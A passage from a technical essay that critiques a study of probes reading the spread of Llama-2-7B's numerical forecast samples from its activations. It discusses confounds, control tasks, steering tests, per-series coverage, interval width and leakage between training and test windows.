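where Vₘ is the variance of log|median| across series and Vₛ is the variance of log(IQR). If the medians vary twice as much as the IQRs, measured by standard deviation on the log scale, r is 0.89. If they vary equally, it is 0.71. A probe that knows nothing about spread could therefore come close to the reported 0.90 under the first assumption, though not under the second.

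The synthetic data is likely to include small medians with ordinary spreads, because the random vertical shift can move a curve across zero without reducing its noise. Balancing the data by the size of the median, in bins that start at 0.001, then gives small medians more weight.

Other features of the test strengthen the evidence for the probe. In data that mix several scales, series with large medians also tend to have large IQRs. Dividing the IQR by the median then removes variation that the two share, so the formula above overstates the artefact. Errors in the predicted median also make the match worse, and the probe's ratios agreed with the true ones despite such errors. If the true median is 0.01 and the probe predicts 0.03, its ratio is a third of the true value even when its IQR is exact.

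The layer study may avoid the problem, because Piskorz and colleagues describe its measure as the correlation between predicted and sampled IQR and do not mention any division. But if the data mix scales, that measure has the opposite weakness, because the series with the largest numbers dominate it.

A cleaner test would compare undivided IQRs among series whose medians are of similar size. Another would divide both IQRs by the same quantity, such as the range of the input series, so that a good prediction of the median cannot improve the result. Either test needs only the existing predictions and samples.

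### What the probe could compute for itself

If the correlation holds up in such a test, a network can predict the spread from the activations. Saying that the model encodes the spread usually implies more, namely that the model has computed the spread and holds it in a form that a simple readout can recover.

With fixed weights and sampling settings, the text of the series determines the model's predictive distribution, so a large enough network with enough training data could predict every quantile from the series alone. The activations can make information about the spread of the model's samples easier to extract, but they cannot add to the information already in the series.

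The vector for the final comma is the same for every series at the input to the first layer, so any information about the series in later activations at that position came from earlier tokens through attention. That information may include an estimate of how predictable the series is. It may also include something closer to a copy of the recent values, which the 512 units in the probe's hidden layer may convert into a spread.

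Even a crude calculation from the input numbers could partly predict the spread of the model's samples. Neighbouring values differ by 3.0 on average in the series "112.0, 115.3, 119.8, 121.1," compared with 33.1 in "112.0, 140.2, 95.1, 121.1." Anyone would expect the model's samples to vary more after the second series, and a small network could learn this rule from the numbers without using a language model.

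In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Their probes predicted properties of words, such as part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be succeeding through its own capacity to memorise.

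A similar control for the synthetic series would assign each source curve a random number and train the probe to predict that number from every window cut from the curve. Because training and test windows can share a curve, a probe that recognises curves would score well. A high score would mean that the result for spread might also depend partly on this overlap. The control would not settle whether the model or the probe computes the spread, because a probe that memorises poorly could still measure how much a series fluctuates.

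To test whether the model computes the spread, the most useful comparison is a network trained on the raw series, with the same 100 samples as targets and the same pinball loss. Piskorz and colleagues report baselines only for their single-number probes, not for spread. If the raw-series network predicted IQRs equally well, the probe's success would be no evidence that the model had computed them, and there would be little practical reason to run the language model. If the network did clearly worse with the same amount of training data, the activations would have to hold the spread in a form that is easier to extract than from the raw series.

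In one respect, the case for the probe is stronger than this gap suggests. The probe predicts the behaviour of a particular language model, including habits that have little to do with the noise in the series, such as a tendency to round or occasionally add a digit. A network that sees only the series has to learn these habits from scratch, while the probe reads activations from the model that has them. The baseline might therefore perform much worse than the probe.

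Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a scale. The floor is the share of variance in the target, R², that a chosen set of simple inputs explains. The ceiling is the share that the full input can explain, and the probe's score is placed between them:

U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the spread of a model's samples, the ceiling is close to 1, apart from the error in estimating an IQR from 100 samples. If a probe explains 80% of the variance in log(IQR) and the average jump between neighbouring values explains 60%, then U is 0.2 / 0.4, or one half. The probe therefore explains only half of the variance that the average jump leaves unexplained. This correction can matter. When Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics, some of the claims held up against a floor computed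 from the text, but the text largely explained others.

Garg also gives some of the best evidence that a transformer can compute a hidden variance. Small transformers, with up to 794,000 parameters, learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Their input included each study's result and sampling variance, but not how much the true effects varied between studies. To weight the studies well, the transformers had to infer this variation from the scatter of the results, much as a forecaster infers noise from a series.

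Probes explained 64% of the variance in this hidden quantity. An exact calculation put the ceiling at 76% and the floor at zero, so the probes recovered 84% of the variance available to them. With linear readouts only, the activations added 0.64 to the R² that the sampling variances gave alone. A linear readout can only form a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of the copied results can produce the squared differences that scatter depends on. The transformer must therefore have done at least part of that calculation.

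Unlike in the Llama-2-7B case, Garg trained the transformers for a task that requires the hidden variance, and that variance is a property of the data rather than the spread of the model's own answers. Still, the experiment suggests testing whether a linear probe can predict log(IQR) from Llama's activations. Such a probe computes only a weighted sum, so success would leave much less for the probe to compute. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the activations might encode the spread in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

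Work on arithmetic offers another way to separate what the model computes from what the probe computes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, additions such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. In the last few layers, non-linear probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time. They predicted the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, although the model had answered half of the questions wrongly.

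Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves from the two numbers being added. Probes trained at layer 5 recovered the digits of these numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could predict the sum well only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum well at layer 5. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model has already computed.

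The small training set weakens their argument. With 560 training examples, a probe may be unable to learn addition even from perfectly readable numbers. The quantile probes have at least 14,000 training series, each with 100 samples, so they have more opportunity to learn a calculation of their own.

Information about the median peaks around layer 30, as expected for a quantity that the model computes late, shortly before it writes a number. Information about the spread has no comparable peak in the layers that Piskorz and colleagues tested, so they have better evidence that the model itself computes the median than that it computes the spread.

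### Spread in text answers

Researchers had already predicted the spread of sampled answers from activations when the answers were text. The measure they used is semantic entropy. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If eight of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, in whatever wording, and two name Sydney, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is

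−0.8 · ln 0.8 − 0.2 · ln 0.2 = 0.50

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. The probes worked even on activations from the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. They also generalized to new datasets better than probes trained to predict whether the answer was correct.

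The quantile probe extends this idea from two categories to a numerical scale. Predicting that an IQR will be 3.4 and not 6 is a finer task than distinguishing high from low entropy, but Kossen and colleagues used linear probes, which can do less computation of their own. Their result makes it more plausible that a model's activations reflect how much its answers will vary, but it does not show how finely they do so for numbers.

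Many other uncertainty probes target something other than the spread of a model's samples. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, predicted whether a model's answer would be correct. They fitted linear models that predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before, separately for right and wrong answers, and combined the results into one score. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, this score should be low, but a probe for spread should predict a narrow distribution because the model's answers don't vary.

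The experiments also include a baseline that would be useful for numbers, the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. The measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, the best probe of the activations barely improved on the answer's probability for Llama-3.1-8B (0.812 against 0.809), but it did much better for Qwen3-8B (0.829 against 0.650).

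For a number, the corresponding baseline would be the probabilities of the first token, which the model computes in the same forward pass as the activations. These probabilities do not determine the IQR, but they may predict it fairly well across many series. A quantile probe adds something only to the extent that it predicts the IQR better than they do.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A model could compute the spread and hold it in its activations without using it to produce the number. Garg notes that several studies have found that information a probe can decode need not affect the model's output. The only direct test is to change that information and see whether the samples change.

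Piskorz and colleagues report no such intervention for spread. They suggest that much of the model's numerical "reasoning" happens while it processes the input, and that writing the digits mostly expresses the result. This is a stronger claim than their claim that activations carry the spread, which could be true even if the model worked out the later digits afresh when it reached them.

In a transformer, the last layer's output at the final comma affects only the choice of the first token. Later tokens can draw on what earlier layers computed at the comma, but not on that output, so the model can't use any information the output contains about the spread of later digits when generating those digits. The model could use such information from layers 25 to 31, which also feed the probe.

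If a series hovers around 100, the next value could start with 9 or 1, and the first digit would be hard to predict at the comma without using some information about uncertainty. Nearly every plausible next value in a series near 150 starts with 1, so the model doesn't need to estimate the spread in advance to predict the first digit. Comparing probes on the two kinds of series would show whether spread is readable only where the first digit depends on it.

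Experiments that alter how a model represents number values offer indirect support. Piskorz and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the layers that hold numerical content altered the model's output. Štefánik and colleagues report that strengthening the wave pattern in a model's number representations can reduce its arithmetic errors. Both results concern a number's value, which a model might use without using any estimate of spread.

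There is also evidence that models don't always use the information a probe can read from their activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied questions about which of two numbers is larger. A linear classifier could read the answer from the activations, even when the numbers were so close that separate estimates of their sizes were too noisy to compare, yet the models often answered incorrectly. Adding the classifier's loss to the model's training improved the accuracy of its stated answers by 3.22%, which suggests that better internal information helps somewhat.

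Activation steering could provide the missing test for spread. Researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs and observe how its output changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists uncertainty among the properties that researchers have steered, alongside refusal and personality. The paper also describes how the vector is commonly found, by subtracting the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for another.

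For numbers, both groups could contain series with a median near 120, with an IQR near 3 in one group and near 30 in the other. A researcher would subtract the narrow group's average activation from the wide group's, add the result to the activation at the final comma of the example series, and draw 100 new samples. If their IQR rose well above 3.4 while their median stayed near 123, that would suggest the model uses this direction to set the spread of its samples.

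A wider spread of samples would be weak evidence on its own, because almost any damage to the activations could make the answers more erratic. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much widening to expect from damage. Subtracting the original vector on a series with widely scattered samples would be a stricter test, since damage is unlikely to narrow the spread while leaving the median unchanged.

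## Coverage on held-out series

Piskorz and colleagues tested the predicted intervals on the 10% of series they had kept out of training, counting how many of the model's samples fell inside them. For all three models tested this way, average coverage was close to the nominal level. However, the published figures suggest that coverage varies a good deal from one series to the next, and an average over thousands of series can be right even when many of the individual intervals are wrong.

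### Counting the samples inside an interval

For one series, coverage is

c = (number of samples between L and U) / (total number of samples)

where L and U are the quantiles that the probe predicts for the two ends of the interval. The ten samples for the example series were 118.2, 120.5, 121.9, 122.6, 123.1, 123.4, 124.0, 125.3, 127.8 and 141.0. If the probe predicts 121.0 and 125.5 for the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, six of the ten samples lie between them, so the 50% interval has a coverage of 60%. If it predicts 116.0 and 133.0 for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, the 90% interval contains nine samples and its coverage is 90%.

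Coverage here refers to the model's samples, not the true next value. Each series in the experiments has 100 samples. Piskorz and colleagues' goal is that, for any given series, the expected share of samples inside the interval equals the nominal level. However, they report c averaged over all test series at one scale, and this average can match the nominal level even if coverage is too high for some series and too low for others.

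### Results for three models

The table lists the average coverage for Llama-2-7B in percent, with standard errors.

| Dataset scale D | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 0.2 |
| 10 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 96.1 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 95.7 ± 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 48.2 ± 0.3 | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.2 |

Every figure is within 2.7 points of its nominal level. The 90% and 95% intervals all contain slightly too many samples. If the standard errors are right, several gaps are larger than chance would explain (48.2 is six standard errors below 50), but gaps of this size would matter little in practice.

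The other two models have the following average coverage for the 90% interval.

| Dataset scale D | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 0.4 |
| 10 | 91.8 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 88.0 ± 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 87.3 ± 0.3 |

Llama-3-8B behaves like Llama-2-7B. For Phi-3.5-mini, coverage falls as the scale grows. At the largest scale, its 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contain only 47.3%, 87.3% and 93.8% of samples.

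### Why the average tends to come out right

Training with the pinball loss pushes average coverage towards the nominal level whether or not the activations contain anything useful. For one series, the slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, where q is the predicted quantile, τ is its level, and F(q) is the share of samples below q. A standard network has a constant in its last layer that shifts every scaled prediction by the same amount. Training adjusts this constant until the slopes average to zero over the training series, which means the average of F(q) equals τ. Then 5% of all training samples lie below the predicted 0.05 quantiles and 5% lie above the predicted 0.95 quantiles, so the average coverage of the 90% interval is 90%.

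The argument does not depend on what the inputs are, so it would also hold for a probe that received random numbers instead of activations. In practice the balance is approximate, because training stops early, a penalty keeps the weights small, and the final prediction averages over three powers of ten.

Average coverage can be exact without any network. One way is to pool all the samples in a dataset and use the pool's 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles as the interval for every series. This interval contains 90% of the samples on average, but at scale 1 it would be very wide. Guessing the training average for every series gives a squared error of about 0.26, which implies that the sample means alone have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across series. If those means were normally distributed, their 90% interval would be about 1.7 wide.

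Near-nominal average coverage is therefore weak evidence that activations encode uncertainty. The correlation between predicted and sampled IQRs is a more direct test, despite the problem with medians near zero.

Good average coverage on new data isn't guaranteed, though. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained networks on 57 tabular datasets and tested them on new examples from the same source. For a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves, a strict test rejected calibration on 11 of the 57. The network may fit its training outcomes too closely, so that its calibration in training doesn't carry over to new data. The quantile probe is less prone to this because it is trained on 100 samples for each series, while an ordinary regression network is trained on one outcome for each input.

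Dheur and Ben Taieb also used a stricter measure than interval coverage. For each of many levels α, they computed the share of outcomes below the predicted α quantile and averaged the distance between that share and α. This measure detects offsetting errors at the two ends of an interval. For example, a 90% interval with 1% of samples below it and 9% above it has the correct coverage, but both ends are too low. Piskorz and colleagues report coverage only for whole intervals. The share of samples below each of the seven quantiles would show whether any of their results depend on such errors.

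### Errors that cancel across series

Errors can also cancel between series. Marginal coverage is the average over all inputs, and conditional coverage is the coverage for one input or one kind of input. If a 90% interval has a coverage of 80% on half the series and 100% on the other half, its marginal coverage is 90%, although its coverage is wrong on both halves. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (2026) calls this error cancellation and gives the example of a self-driving car that is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather.

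A probe with no information about spread would produce this same pattern. Suppose the samples are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the series and 4 for the other half. A probe that predicts every median correctly but always extends its 90% interval 5.1 units either side of the median would cover nearly all the samples in the low-spread series and 80% in the high-spread series, for an average of 90%. Its 50% interval, extending 1.19 units either side, would cover 77% and 23%, for an average of 50%.

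Less extreme versions of this problem are likely in any probe that reads spread imperfectly. When a probe cannot precisely predict how wide an interval should be, minimising the loss pulls its predictions toward the average width. Its intervals are then too wide where the model's samples agree and too narrow where they scatter. The narrow intervals are the worse error for anyone who relies on the probe to flag uncertain forecasts.

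In most applications, conditional coverage is hard to measure because each input comes with a single outcome, which is either inside the interval or outside it. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data. Measuring it is easier for the quantile probe because each series has 100 samples. Anyone who has the data can compute c for each series, with a sampling error of about 3 points when the true value is 90%. A histogram of these values would show how well the average represents the individual series. Piskorz and colleagues do not publish one, but their standard errors allow an estimate of the spread.

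### How much coverage varies between series

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. The dataset for scale 1 has about 18,000 series, of which 10%, or 1,800, are test series. A standard error of 0.3 points therefore implies that coverage varies between series with a standard deviation of

0.3 × √1,800 ≈ 13 points.

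If every series had a true coverage of 90%, drawing 100 samples would produce a standard deviation of only √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The table repeats the calculation for the other scales and intervals.

| Dataset scale D | Test series | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 21 | 21 | 14 |
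| 10,000 | 6,000 | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Sampling noise alone | | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These figures are inferred on the assumption that Piskorz and colleagues computed the standard errors across test series, which the paper does not state. They did not treat all 180,000 samples at scale 1 as independent, because the error for the 90% interval would then have been below 0.1 points instead of the published 0.3. But the errors could describe variation between repeated training runs, in which case they can't be used to estimate variation between series. Rounding adds some uncertainty too, since the published 0.3 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, which puts the first estimate for the 90% interval between 11 and 15 points.

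If the assumption holds, coverage varies across series at least as much as in the 80%-and-100% example, where the standard deviation is 10 points. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so no series can be more than 9 points above the 91% average, and most of the variation has to come from series with low coverage.

The standard deviation doesn't determine how many such series there are. For the 90% interval at scale 1, the estimated standard deviation after subtracting sampling noise is consistent with a probe that covers about 96% of the samples for 85% of the series and about 61% for the rest. It is equally consistent with coverage of about 93% for 98% of the series and about 4% for the remaining 2%. The probe misjudges spread quite often in the first case but is reliable apart from rare breakdowns in the second. Those breakdowns could happen when the classifier picks the wrong power of ten, which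 moves an end of the interval by a factor of ten.

Some of the variation may come from how the samples are distributed rather than from large errors by the probe. Suppose 80 of the 100 samples for a series are exactly 121.1. The correct 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles are then both 121.1, and even a perfect 50% interval contains at least 80% of the samples. A predicted interval from 121.2 to 121.3 misses that value by only 0.1 but may contain almost none of the samples. Coverage is a crude measure for such series, and a histogram of c would need to separate them from series whose samples are spread out.

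### The outer quantiles

The probe's predictions are also least accurate at the ends of the 90% and 95% intervals. The table gives the mean absolute difference between the predicted quantile and the quantile of the 100 samples for Llama-2-7B, with the median for comparison.

| Dataset scale D | 0.025 | 0.05 | Median | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
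| 10 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 1.91 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 62 | 12 | 46 | 116 |
| 10,000 | 843 | 380 | 100 | 483 | 1,172 |

At scale 1, the error at the 0.025 quantile is almost twelve times the error at the median. That error is large for a dataset whose medians all lie between −1 and 1.

Part of this error belongs to the targets and not to the probe, since 100 samples do not pin down an extreme quantile. The standard error of a quantile estimated from n samples is approximately

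√( τ(1 − τ) / n ) / f

where f is the density of the distribution at that quantile. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ and 100 samples, this gives 0.13σ for the median and 0.27σ for the 0.025 quantile. Noise in the targets would therefore make the outer error about twice the median error, not twelve times. To produce an average error of 0.58 by itself, it would need bell curves with a standard deviation of about 2.7, which is wider than the whole range of medians.

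Rare large samples may be a better explanation for the published average error of 0.60. Suppose 97 samples for a series are close to zero and three are close to 30, perhaps because the model misplaced the decimal point. The mean is about 0.9, so the series passes the filter for the scale-1 dataset, but its 0.975 quantile is about 30. If the probe predicts 1 for that quantile, it misses by 29. If 1% of the series were like this, they would add 0.29 to the average error, about half of the published figure. Median errors, or errors divided by the IQR of the samples, would show how accurate the predicted outer quantiles are for an ordinary series.

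Coverage can be good despite large errors in the tails because it depends on how many samples lie outside an interval, not on how far outside they are. In the example with three samples near 30, an upper end of 1 leaves out 3% of the samples, when the correct share is 2.5%. The effect of an error also depends on its direction. On a bell curve, moving the lower end of a 95% interval outward by one standard deviation raises coverage by about 2 points, while moving it inward by the same distance lowers coverage by about 14. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so widening a 95% interval can make its coverage at most 5 points too high.

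### Interval width

Coverage should be reported with a measure that penalises unnecessarily wide intervals. Statisticians call a forecast sharp when its distribution is concentrated and its intervals are narrow. *Calibration of probabilistic predictions* (Ziegel, 2026) repeats the usual standard that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated.

One of Ziegel's simulations shows how much calibrated forecasts can differ in width. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with a variance of 0.09 and a mean that changes from case to case, and the means have a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the mean can contain 90% of the outcomes with intervals 0.99 wide, while one who always forecasts the overall distribution, with variance 1.09, needs intervals 3.4 wide to contain the same share.

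The wide forecast even passes a demanding test called auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow the forecast distribution among all cases that received the same forecast. Because every case receives the same wide forecast, it only has to match the overall distribution. The pooled interval described earlier would also pass for this reason. The test would still detect a probe whose narrow intervals are too narrow and whose wide ones are too wide.

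The pinball loss already combines coverage and width. For a 50% interval, adding the losses at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles gives, for each sample,

0.25 × (U − L) + distance from the sample to the interval

where the distance is zero for samples inside. For a 90% interval, the factor is 0.05. The table applies the formula to three possible 50% intervals for the ten samples of the example series.

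| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121.9 to 125.3 | 60% | 3.4 | 3.18 |
| 110.0 to 123.2 | 50% | 13.2 | 5.85 |
| 122.0 to 123.2 | 20% | 1.2 | 3.39 |

The interval from 110.0 to 123.2 has exactly the right coverage but by far the highest loss, because it extends well below the lowest sample and excludes the upper half of the samples. The first interval runs from the samples' lower quartile to their upper quartile and has the lowest loss, although its coverage is 60% because there are only ten samples.

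*Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* proves that the expected value of such a score is the sum of calibration error, lack of sharpness, and the randomness that would remain under a perfect forecast. Lack of sharpness here means that the forecast doesn't use all the information in the input that bears on the outcome. For a quantile probe, the remaining randomness is the scatter of the model's own samples, which researchers can estimate by sampling.

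One could compare the probe directly with the pooled interval and the quantiles of the first 100 samples by drawing a second 100 samples for each test series and computing the pinball loss of all three on them. Series with large values would again dominate a plain average, so the comparison should divide each loss by a measure of the series' scale. The pooled interval's loss is what a forecaster achieves without looking at the series, while the loss of the first samples' quantiles is close to the best achievable. A probe near the lower end of this range would have good coverage and intervals little wider than necessary. Piskorz and colleagues publish neither average widths nor pinball losses on test series, so the position of their probes in this range is unknown.

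### Finding the series with poor coverage

If coverage varies as much as the standard errors suggest, the next step is to find which series have poor intervals. Braun and colleagues treat this as a prediction task, training a classifier to predict from the input whether the outcome falls inside its interval. If conditional coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% probability. A classifier that does better on data it was not trained on has found inputs where coverage differs from 90%.

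With a suitable scoring rule, the size of the improvement estimates the average distance between conditional coverage and the nominal level. An imperfect classifier misses some of the variation, so the estimate is too low in expectation. The same method can also measure undercoverage and overcoverage separately.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with eight input variables, where the spread of the outcome depended only on the first. Constant-width intervals had 90% marginal coverage, but their conditional coverage was off by 9.8 points on average. With 1,500 test points, the method estimated this deviation at 9.1 points. The more common approach, which clusters the inputs and compares each cluster's coverage with 90%, estimated only 1.6 points. It barely distinguished these intervals from ones with perfect conditional coverage, for which it estimated 1.4 points, because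 the clusters mixed low-noise and high-noise inputs, so overcoverage and undercoverage cancelled out within them. Tests that compare coverage with interval width also failed, because all the intervals had the same width.

Grouping can work much better for the quantile probe, because the features that probably drive coverage are known. Each synthetic series has a recorded curve type, noise level and length, and the median and IQR of its samples. Averaging coverage by noise level, or by deciles of sampled IQR, would show directly whether the probe covers too much when the model's uncertainty is low and too little when it is high. A classifier would help find combinations of features that nobody thought to check, such as short series with medians near zero.

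Local coverage can also be summarized in a single number without a classifier. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) defines a Conditional Validity Index, the average distance between estimated local coverage and the nominal level, and splits it into shortfall and excess. With 100 samples per series, c can serve as the estimate of local coverage. Even a perfect probe would score about 2.4 points on the 90% interval because of sampling noise. Before noise, the index would differ clearly between the two patterns that fit the standard errors at scale 1. It is about 9.5 points (4.4 of shortfall) if 15% of series have 61% coverage and the rest have 96%, and about 4.7 points (1.7 of shortfall) if 2% of series have 4% coverage and the rest have 93%.

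### How new the held-out series are

All of these results come from series that the probe did not see in training, but most of those series come from the same curves as the training series. Piskorz and colleagues used only 280 curves for each scale, cut 120 windows from each curve, and split the windows at random between training and test data.

As a result, almost every test series shares its curve with many training series. The largest dataset has about 60,000 series from at most 1,120 curves (280 at each of four scales). On average, each curve supplies at least 54 series, about 43 of them for training. Many of these series overlap. If the starting points are spread evenly, two 40-value windows from the same 120-point curve share at least one value about 74% of the time.

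The closest matches are windows that end at the same point. For example, the training data might contain "115.3, 119.8, 121.1," and the test data "108.9, 112.0, 115.3, 119.8, 121.1,". The model would probably give similar distributions for the next value after both, and the probe was trained on 100 samples from one of those distributions. Before filtering, a window that ends in the last two thirds of its curve shares its endpoint with about one other window on average, and that other window is in the training data four times out of five.

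Overlap between training and test series matters particularly for coverage, because training almost automatically brings average coverage on the training series close to the nominal level. A test series that nearly copies a training series will then have similar coverage. The published coverage is therefore evidence about new windows from known curves, and coverage on new curves could be worse. Training stops when the loss on the validation series no longer falls, but memorising a curve also improves predictions for validation windows from that curve, so early stopping protects less against memorisation than it seems to.

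*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns against random splits of heavily overlapping windows for this reason, and recommends that both the test split and the validation split keep related records together. A random split is reasonable for predicting further windows of series the probe was trained on, but most people reusing a trained probe would have new series.

The size of the effect varies widely between applications. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to recognise locations in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. Measured performance was 0.14 higher with a random split of overlapping windows than in tests on new phones, and 0.41 higher than in tests on new people. Those gaps include the real difficulty of a new phone or person as well as the leak between training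 and test data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a 2026 comparison of leakage across benchmark datasets, found that keeping all records for the same advertisement together in a click-prediction task changed the score by only 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The quantile probe's coverage might or might not drop on held-out series. With some 34 million weights per quantile, the probe could easily memorise 1,120 curves. But training strongly penalises large weights, and a new curve from one of the same seven formulas would resemble the old ones. Curves with little noise would probably lose the least coverage, because their shape is predictable from the formula, while the probe could predict a noisy curve's fluctuations only if it had been trained on that curve.

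Shared curves also make the standard errors too small. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) studied classifiers of movement data from wearable sensors. The people in the test set were absent from training, but their test windows overlapped. Raising the overlap from zero to 75% gave almost four times as many test windows but less than twice as much information, as measured by the variance of the result. In simulations at 75% overlap, a statistical test that treated the windows as independent found a difference between two equally good classifiers 16.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

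The 1,800 test series at scale 1 probably come mainly from the 280 curves generated at that scale. In the extreme case, where coverage is the same for every window of a curve, the effective number of observations is 280, and the standard error for the 90% interval rises from 0.3 to about 0.8 points. The measured 90.9% would then be about one standard error from 90%. The estimate of 13 points for the variation between series does not change, because it depends on how the published error was computed, not on whether the series are independent.

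Splitting the data by curve would show how much the overlap contributes, without requiring new samples from the language model. A tenth of the curves at one scale is only 28, too few for a precise average. Training ten times, with a different tenth held out each time, would test every curve once and take at most 40 hours per scale, at up to four hours per probe. Piskorz and colleagues keep whole sources out of training in one experiment, which uses real data instead of synthetic curves.

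## Coverage on other domains and other series lengths

A trained probe saves computation only if people can use it on series outside its training data. The coverage results for synthetic series are weak evidence that they can, because most of the test windows came from the same curves as the training windows. Piskorz and colleagues therefore also tested their quantile probes on real series about subjects such as births and air travel, and on synthetic series shorter or longer than those in the training data.

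On real series, average coverage of the 90% interval was 88.5% for a probe trained on other windows from the same datasets, 82.1% for probes trained on other real datasets, and 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic curves. Changing the series length seems to have hurt coverage less than changing the domain, although the test used a narrow range of lengths.

### The Monash and Darts series

The real data consist of about 45,000 sequences from 31 sub-datasets in two public collections. Researchers use the larger collection, the Monash archive, to compare forecasting methods. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) lists 26 primary datasets, mainly from nine domains: tourism, banking, web, energy, sales, economics, transportation, health and nature. The smaller collection comes with Darts, a forecasting library, and supplies eight of the 31 sub-datasets, including monthly airline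 passengers, milk production, sunspots and heart rate.

Piskorz and colleagues took the Monash series from files that Gruver and colleagues had prepared for LLMTime, picking at most 50 series at random from each dataset. They thinned any series with more than 1,000 values by keeping values at regular intervals. For an hourly series that lasts a year (8,760 values), this means keeping every ninth value, so neighbouring values are nine hours apart and the daily cycle is hard to recognise. The test is still fair because the probe has to match the samples the model generates from the same thinned series, but thinning makes some series less like those a forecaster would use.

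They then took up to ten windows from each series at each of the twelve lengths used for the synthetic data (3 to 40 values), so one series can supply up to 120 sequences. As before, they drew 100 samples from Llama-2-7B for each sequence.

The real data spans a much wider range of magnitudes than the synthetic data. Its individual samples vary in size from 10⁻³ to 10¹³, while the synthetic datasets contain only series with a median sample below 10,000.

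Llama-2's training data may include some of the real series. Many blog posts use the Darts series as examples, so *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduces the forecasting model TimesFM, does not rule out contamination in LLMTime's results on them. The airline series starts 112, 118, 132, 129, 121, 135. If a model has memorised it, nearly all its samples after the first five values will be 135, so their spread will be tiny even though the series fluctuates. Synthetic curves contain no examples of this, so a probe trained on them could easily predict too wide an interval.

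Gruver and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC and electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 still matched or beat the purpose-built methods, so its accuracy does not depend on memorisation alone. That check does not cover the spread of Llama-2-7B's samples, but the Darts series can have little effect on average coverage because the eight series supply at most 960 sequences, about 2% of the total.

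### Three sets of training data

Piskorz and colleagues trained probes in three ways, each making the test data less familiar than the last. The table gives the coverage of the 90% interval, with standard errors, and the share of the model's samples that fall outside it.

| Probe | Training data | New in the test | Coverage (%) | Samples outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | a random 80% of all real sequences | the window | 88.5 ± 0.1 | 11.5 |
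| Five-fold | about four fifths of the real sub-datasets | the sub-dataset | 82.1 ± 0.2 | 17.9 |
| Synthetic | synthetic curves at all four scales | all the real data | 67.7 ± 0.4 | 32.3 |

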